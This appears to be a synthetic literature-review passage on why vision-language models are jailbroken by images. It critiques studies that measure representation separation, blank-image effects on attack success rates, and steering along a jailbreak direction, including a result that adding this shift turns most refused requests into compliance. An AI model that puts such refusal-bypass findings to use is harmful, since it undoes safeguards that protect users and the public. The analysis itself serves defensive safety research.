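Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, investigated why VLMs seemed easy both to attack and to defend. Safety training, for example, cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's ASR on FigStep from 92.9% to zero, although models trained this way also refused many harmless requests. To explain why the attacks were easy, the paper compared a base language model, the VLM built on it given only text, and the same VLM given text and an image.

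Guo and colleagues compared three LLaVA models, with and without images, to their base models. They used harmful and harmless instructions from the VLGuard dataset and plotted the final-layer features in two dimensions. The two kinds of instruction formed separate groups in the base models and mostly stayed apart in the VLMs when the input was text only, but they overlapped when it included images. Guo and colleagues concluded that images, not fine-tuning, cause the vulnerability, though they call this explanation tentative.

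The plots use t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep similar vectors close together on the page. A clear gap between two groups is some evidence that the model represents them differently, but the difference could be in topic or phrasing rather than harm. An overlap is weaker evidence that it represents them alike, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the original thousands of dimensions. The sizes of the groups and the distances between them are also unreliable. The plots can't show whether the model uses the difference when it refuses.

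The overlap could result from how Guo's group averaged the features. For text-only inputs, they averaged over the text tokens, but for inputs with an image they averaged over the text and visual tokens together. LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into 576 visual tokens, so a 24-token instruction would make up only 4% of the average. VLGuard also pairs the same safe image with a harmful and a harmless instruction. If the image comes first, as it usually does with LLaVA, its hidden states can't depend on the words that follow. The two averages would then share 96% of their tokens, and the points would nearly coincide even if the model still separated the instructions well.

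Guo's group also measured the models' attention to images. With harmless instructions, the models attended more to harmful images than to safe ones. For a given image, attention was nearly the same whether or not the instruction was harmful. These measurements don't show that models complied more often when they attended more to the image.

### A blank image with opposite effects on two models

*PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from MMJailBench, measured separation and ASR on the same models. It filtered and extended the AdvBench list to get 400 harmful requests, and paired each with a similar harmless one. Its separation score is the distance between the centres of the harmful and harmless groups, divided by the average spread within a group. The score is calculated from the full vectors, which avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot.

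The measurements cover LLaVA, whose developers retrained the language model along with the image components, and Llama 3.2-Vision, whose developers froze the language model and added cross-attention layers. The separation scores below come from the fifth-to-last layer.

| Input | LLaVA: separation | LLaVA: ASR (%) | Llama: separation | Llama: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.454 | 37.00 | 1.884 | 24.25 |
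| Text with neutral emojis | 0.336 | 47.25 | 1.491 | 18.00 |
| Text + blank white image | 0.344 | 64.50 | 0.932 | 15.00 |
| Text + picture with matching topic and safety label | 0.343 | 74.50 | 0.924 | 11.75 |
| Text + picture with opposite safety label | 0.313 | 70.50 | 0.752 | 8.25 |
| Text + picture of the request in words | 0.291 | 76.50 | 0.801 | 3.50 |

LLaVA's ASR rose by 27.5 points with a blank image and by another 10 with a matching picture, so the presence effect accounts for nearly three quarters of the total increase. This agrees with the large blank-image effects on LLaVA-1.5-7B described earlier. The wording mattered here too, since a blank image added only 9 points when the text contained emojis.

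Even on LLaVA, separation and ASR are only loosely related. Emojis reduced separation slightly more than the blank image did, but raised the ASR by only 10 points. Separation was almost the same with the blank image and the matching picture, but their ASRs differed by 10 points.

On Llama, the ASR fell along with the separation instead of rising. A blank image halved the separation and lowered the ASR by 9 points, and all the other images lowered the ASR further. *PolyJailbreak* attributes the model's low ASR to its separation, which stayed well above LLaVA's. That might explain why the blank image didn't make Llama more compliant, but not why Llama became less compliant. Lower separation alone is therefore poor evidence that an image has weakened refusal.

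The paper nevertheless reports that pictures raised Llama's attack success rate from 21.13% to 32.5%, averaged over plain and emoji text. The second figure comes from an "overall" column that is higher than the rate for any single condition. That column must therefore count a request as a success if any of several inputs worked, so requests with pictures had extra chances to succeed.

The paper disagrees with Guo's group on the role of fine-tuning. It concludes that fine-tuning weakened refusal, because LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 45.0% with text alone, compared with 36.5% for Vicuna, its base model. But the table above gives LLaVA 37.0% on what appear to be the same requests, which would leave almost no gap. With either figure, the blank image raised LLaVA's ASR by more than fine-tuning did (19.5 points versus 8.5 using 45.0%, or 27.5 versus 0.5 using 37.0%).

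That supports Guo's ranking of the two causes on this model, but the causes aren't really alternatives. Vicuna can't process images, so a picture's effect on LLaVA depends on how LLaVA's developers taught it to process them. Llama's developers did this differently, and a blank picture had the opposite effect. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that freezing the language model was the reason for the opposite effect.

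### Measuring the shift towards compliance

A measure tied more closely to refusal comes from Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They began with the last token's hidden state, h, at each layer, and calculated how far the image moved it:

Δh = h(image and text) − h(text alone).

Much of this movement simply reflects what the picture shows. To isolate the part related to jailbreaks, they averaged the hidden states of 50 harmful inputs that the model had refused and 50 that had succeeded. The jailbreak direction, d, is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the first average to the second. The jailbreak-related shift is the part of the movement that lies along this arrow:

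s = Δh · d.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (0, 0) for refused requests and (3, 4) for successful ones. The jailbreak direction would be (0.6, 0.8). If a picture moved a request's hidden state by (5, 0), the jailbreak-related shift would be 5 × 0.6 = 3, or 60% of the total movement. Subtracting that shift would leave a movement of (3.2, −2.4), at right angles to the jailbreak direction.

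On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shift made up more than 30% of the movement for most successful jailbreaks and less than 10% for most harmless inputs. Some of this gap is expected, because the direction was calculated from the difference between successes and refusals. But directions calculated from three datasets were similar, and each worked on the other two datasets, so the result isn't specific to the 100 examples.

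The labels also deserve some trust, because Wei and colleagues used only examples on which a keyword check and two judge models agreed. Guo and colleagues had found that keyword checks and Llama Guard usually agreed no better than chance.

The researchers covered pictures related to each request with decreasing amounts of noise, and both the shift and the ASR rose as more of the picture became visible. Pure noise gave the smallest shift in the series. This is evidence for a content effect inside the model, but it leaves the presence effect largely unexplained. The paper reports that a blank image raised LLaVA's ASR, but its measurements of the shift start with pure noise, so they don't directly establish whether a blank image produces the shift.

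### Does the model still register the harm?

Wei and colleagues argue that a VLM recognises a harmful request even when an image gets it to comply. In their data, a simple classifier could use the hidden states in the middle and later layers to separate harmless inputs, refused requests and successful jailbreaks almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues had argued that images stop the model from distinguishing harmful inputs from harmless ones.

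The classifier could have separated harmless from harmful inputs by the style of the questions or pictures rather than by harmfulness, because the harmless examples came from an ordinary instruction dataset and the harmful ones from two jailbreak benchmarks. Wei's group also points out that many jailbroken answers contained safety warnings, but their list of warning phrases includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which also appear in many kinds of harmless answers.

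Both accounts may be right, for different attacks. In Wei's main data, the text states the harm openly, so a model has a good chance of detecting it. Other attacks hide the harm, such as the visual replacements described earlier, which show a harmless object in place of a harmful one. Azulay and colleagues studied these attacks in Qwen3-VL-32B. They calculated a refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how closely each input's hidden states aligned with it. In the later layers, pictures with a replaced object produced a much weaker refusal signal than pictures that showed the harmful object.

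They describe this as shutting down the refusal mechanism. A simpler reading is that the model detected less harm because the picture contained less harmful content. The text version of the attack also succeeded almost as often on this model, so the weak signal doesn't mean that images are especially effective at suppressing refusal.

### Removing the shift

Wei's group also edited LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states while it processed the same texts and images. They subtracted the jailbreak-related shift whenever it exceeded 20% of the total movement. As a control, they made an edit of the same size in a random direction.

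| ASR (%) on LLaVA-1.5-7B | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.9 | 81.4 |
| Half the shift removed | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| Whole shift removed | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Same-sized edit in a random direction | 84.2 | 81.7 |

In the reverse test, adding a typical jailbreak shift to inputs that the model had refused turned 79.9% of them into successful jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for a random direction. These results are the strongest evidence in this literature for a causal claim about hidden states. The input never changed, so neither wording nor image content can explain the difference, and the random edits show that an arbitrary disturbance does not have the same effect.

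The results show that this direction controls whether LLaVA complies, but it is less clear how much of the original compliance came from the image. If the edit only undid the image's contribution, the ASR should return to its text-only level, which the paper's defence results don't include. If LLaVA would have complied with 40% of these requests without an image, for example, an ASR of 12.4% would mean that the edit had made it more cautious than it is with text alone. The edit may make LLaVA more likely to refuse in general, which would be useful as a defence but wouldn't measure the image's effect.

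"Restores refusal" is also slightly too strong, because the study counted every answer that wasn't a successful jailbreak as a refusal. Some of the edited answers to harmful requests may have been poor answers rather than clear refusals. Tests on ordinary questions showed almost no loss of quality, but they can't rule this out, because the edit rarely activates on those questions.

CMRM, an earlier defence that Wei's group tested for comparison, bears more directly on the presence effect. It measures how a blank image shifts the hidden states for a given request, then subtracts that shift when the real image is present. On MM-SafetyBench with generated pictures, it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR from 80.6% to 49.2%. On HADES, the ASR fell only from 77.3% to 73.8%, although a blank image had raised it by 28 points on that dataset. On a third dataset, the ASR rose from 39.3% to 46.2%.

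The movement caused by a blank image therefore doesn't seem to be a constant that researchers can subtract from every picture. CMRM also lowered LLaVA's score on a test of general ability from 32.1 to 15.3, so even the large drop on MM-SafetyBench may partly reflect damage to the model.

The interventions with random controls were tested only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model. Wei and colleagues tested their defence on newer models, but these complied much less often even without it. On HADES, the defence lowered the ASR from 11.1% to 2.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 2.4% to 0.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B. The unrelated photographs in Chen's control barely changed how recent models answered plain requests. A large presence effect may occur mainly in older models like LLaVA-1.5, though the blank-image result for Pixtral-12B shows that it isn't unique to them.

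### Looking for the source of a content effect

Wei and colleagues also ranked five generated pictures for each HADES request by similarity to the request. The best-matching pictures produced larger shifts and higher ASRs. Each rank contained the same requests, so their wording can't explain the trend, but pictures at different ranks could differ in more than relevance. The trend agrees with Chen's finding that matching scenes strengthened an attack on Qwen3-VL-8B.

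For MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues looked for traces of a different content effect, the higher ASR with authorisation documents. They compared Gemma 3 12B's hidden states for inputs with a document and inputs with a picture of a danger. The hidden states diverged in the later layers, most sharply at layer 42. A direction calculated from some of the pairs also separated the two kinds of input in the remaining pairs, in every category of harm. At layer 42, the model also attended less to the harm-related words and to the image when the input included a document.

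These measurements show that Gemma represents documents and danger scenes differently, which we would expect whether or not the difference affects refusal. The researchers compared kinds of picture. They didn't compare complying answers with refusals, and they didn't edit the hidden states. Their suggestion that documents weaken refusal by drawing attention away from harmful words is plausible but untested. The diagnostics also have no text-only or blank condition, so they can't help explain the small presence effect in the benchmark's image comparison.

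Chen and colleagues tested whether attention could explain their result. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the sub-images containing the harmful text received a disproportionate share of attention, but that share didn't vary with the ASR or explain why matching scenes made the attack more effective. A second probe, meant to measure how closely the model related each scene to the request, was too noisy to use. They therefore claim no mechanism, and the evidence for their effect remains the behavioural comparison between matching and reassigned scenes.
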